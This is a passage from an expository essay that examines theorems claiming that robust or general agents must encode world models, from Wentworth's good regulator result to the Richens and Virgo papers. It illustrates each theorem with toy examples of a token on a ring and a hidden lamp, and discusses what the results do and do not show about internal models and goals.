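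In the general version, the evidence may leave the state uncertain. Wentworth proves that the stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states if four conditions hold: the regulator makes optimal decisions, it must store early information for later use, it stores as little as it can, and its task depends on later information and can vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities would require different choices in at least one task.

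This is a much better theorem, and it explains why the seeker needs no model. The seeker has only one task and can look at the token before every move. Touchette and Lloyd's bound on feedback requires the seeker to take in information about the token, but not to store any.

### Models from adaptation to known changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) derive a richer model from a stronger form of robustness. Their agent makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables, some of which it may not see. It must still decide well after "local interventions", each of which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Such a rule might set a switch to "on", reverse it, or raise a temperature by two degrees. The agent must also handle mixtures, where each of several interventions happens with a stated probability. It knows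 which intervention or mixture it faces, but it can't retrain. A doctor is in this position when she moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment.

The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's. Richens and Everitt show that if the regret is zero for all these changes, the agent's decisions are almost always enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes.

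The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden lamp is on, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Turning on a switch lights the lamp with probability 0.8, but we don't know this figure. We tell the agent that the switch is on, and that with probability 1 − q someone has also forced the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent guesses "on" only if

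0.8 × q > 0.5, which means q > 0.625

We try different values of q and find that its guess changes at 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives us the 0.8 we were looking for. We can then do the same with the switch off. If we get a different figure, the switch affects the lamp.

An agent with some regret may change its guess a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.1, the change can come anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, which puts our estimate between about 0.73 and 0.89. In general, while the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and we may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

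The theorem doesn't cover the seeker, for two reasons. First, it requires that the agent's decision not change the environment, and the seeker moves the token. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction could be removed. Second, it requires that the agent not see everything that matters to its utility. Someone who can see the lamp, for example, doesn't need to know anything about switches. The seeker is in the same position because it can see the token.

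### Questioning an agent about many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their environment and see its complete state. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input, which can be a series of sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between several such series. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

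Suppose the ring has a faulty motor, so that the command "clockwise" moves the token anticlockwise 30% of the time. We can extract this figure from a competent agent by giving it a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require it to give the command on cell 1 ten times, returning the token there after each attempt. The first way succeeds if the token slips to cell 0 at most k times, and the second if it slips more often than that. The two ways begin with different moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

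The chance of at most two slips is about 38%, so for k = 2 the agent should choose the second way. The chance of at most three is about 65%, so for k = 3 it should choose the first. Its choice changes at three slips out of ten, so we estimate the probability of a slip as 3/10. Repeating this for every cell, command and result gives us a complete model of the ring.

For a transition with true probability P, the theorem limits the error in the estimate:

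error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. With P = 0.3 and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones, the error is at most about 0.14. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the maximum error falls to about 0.05. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the maximum error for 100 attempts is still about 0.06. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains this level of success on very long goals. It may still lack information about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

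Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Their choices may show which action is more likely to bring about a given state, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever those effects are, so the agent's choices don't rule out any value of the transition probability P.

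The result doesn't apply to the seeker either, because the seeker takes no goals as input. A seeker with a dial for setting the target cell could be given eight goals, but each has a depth of 1, at which the formula divides by zero and so provides no guarantee.

### Did the experiments find hidden models?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth up to 100. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further. For the agents with the least training, the error never fell below 0.155, presumably because they had learned less about the environment.

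All the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway, which is encouraging. But every agent planned with an explicit model it had learned, and the method recovered this model from the agent's choices alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show the more surprising part of the claim, that agents built without a model acquire one.

Even for those agents, the theorem would show only that someone could work out a model from their policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem just by looking up its moves in a table that lists the right move for every goal and every history. We could recover an accurate map of the ring by putting our questions to this agent, yet it would never predict where a move leads or compare two results, as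 the agent-model account requires. Such a table would be extremely large for long goals, so a real agent probably has to generate its answers from something more compact. That is a good reason to expect a model in practice, but it depends on memory limits that aren't part of the theorem.

Researchers can test whether a system uses an internal model by altering the part that seems to represent the world. Richens and Everitt describe a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position. This is evidence that the system uses the representation, which we couldn't get from its policy alone.

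*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then trains language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond. Such training may well be useful, but the theorem is a weak argument for it, because if every general agent already encodes a world model in its policy, developers don't necessarily have to train one separately.

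### What the theorems need from a deterministic world

Both Richens theorems start from what an agent would do in many situations. If the agent runs once, with one goal, we observe its behaviour in at most one of them. We can observe others if we can reset the agent and run it again, but otherwise they involve goals it never receives and changes it never faces. The theorems therefore derive a model from counterfactual competence, so they can't replace the counterfactuals in the robustness account with an internal fact that we could establish from a single history.

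The 2025 theorem applies to deterministic environments too. If P is 0 or 1, then P(1 − P) is 0, so the limit on the error is also 0. A single attempt is enough to show why. Suppose the motor works perfectly and the agent chooses between "the command moves the token from cell 1 to cell 2" and "it moves the token somewhere else". The second is impossible, so an agent with any failure rate below 100% has to choose the first.

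The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other is more restrictive. The ring meets it if the machine can move the token both ways, but a kitchen in which eggs break does not. The environment also must not determine which action the agent takes. A deterministic rule may fix the result of each command, but not which command comes next. A part of the world such as the ring can meet this condition, but the universe as a whole can't, because it receives no commands from outside.

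The 2024 theorem fits determinism less well. It holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. Environments with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 also have zero volume, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one. The method may still work. If the switch always lights the lamp, the agent's guess changes at q = 0.5, and we correctly infer a probability of 1. But the method also needs the mixtures, and an agent that knew whether someone had forced the lamp off would have nothing to weigh up. In a deterministic world, the probability q has to come from the agent's ignorance of whether the lamp was forced off or from how often that happens over many trials.

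### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) study deterministic systems and treat the model as partly dependent on an observer's description. An agent and its environment each have a state, and together they form one deterministic system. The observer chooses which joint states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is at least one set of good joint states that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the agent updates in response to what it senses. These beliefs are about what is possible and don't include probabilities.

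Let the good states be those with the token on cells 1 to 4. Starting from cell 1, the counter passes through four joint states and stays in the last, so these four form a suitable collection. An observer can interpret "three moves left" as the belief that the token is on cell 1, "two moves left" as the belief that it is on cell 2, and so on. Under this interpretation, the belief the counter holds at each step of the run is true.

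Now suppose the seeker stores only its next move. During the same run, it stores "clockwise" while the token is on cells 1, 2 and 3, and "rest" when the token reaches cell 4. The observer can interpret "clockwise" only as the belief that the token is on one of the first three cells. The observer therefore attributes a more detailed model to the counter than to the seeker, even though only the seeker responds to where the token is.

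In this case, the theorem needs no states outside the actual run, but it also gives us no reason to call one machine goal-directed and not the other. We could tell the machines apart by requiring the collection to include fresh starts on cells 2, 3 and 4, but that would bring back unrealised alternatives. The seeker would pass, and the counter would fail because it takes the token from cell 2 to cell 5.

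Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial. A regulator with one internal state, like the machine that always tilts the ring, can have only one belief. They use this to explain why researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They also hold that different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system, although the patterns that make an attribution possible are real. This is close to Dennett's position, and it doesn't supply the internal goal that the agent-model account requires.

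### Does a model of the world include a goal?

None of these theorems derives a goal. Wentworth and the two Richens papers specify the utility or the task in advance, and Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose the good states. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. Since inverse reinforcement learning needs the world model and their method needs the goal, we can't combine them to extract both from behaviour alone.

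The reversed-map planner's run from cell 1, for instance, is consistent with either a wrong map or a different goal. Richens and colleagues have a version of their theorem for such cases that only requires the agent to do well by the standards of its own model. Their method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. If the planner could accept their more complicated goals, its choices would show that it expects "clockwise" to take the token from cell 1 to cell 0. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and is pursuing the goals we give it.

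An agent that accepts different goals must register in some way which one it has received, or its moves couldn't depend on the goal. Registering the goal may be enough to count as representing it, but this ability is a premise of the theorem, and the premise doesn't apply to the seeker. A recovered map of the ring wouldn't show a represented goal either, because the same map would work equally well for a machine that takes the token to cell 0 and one that takes it to cell 4.
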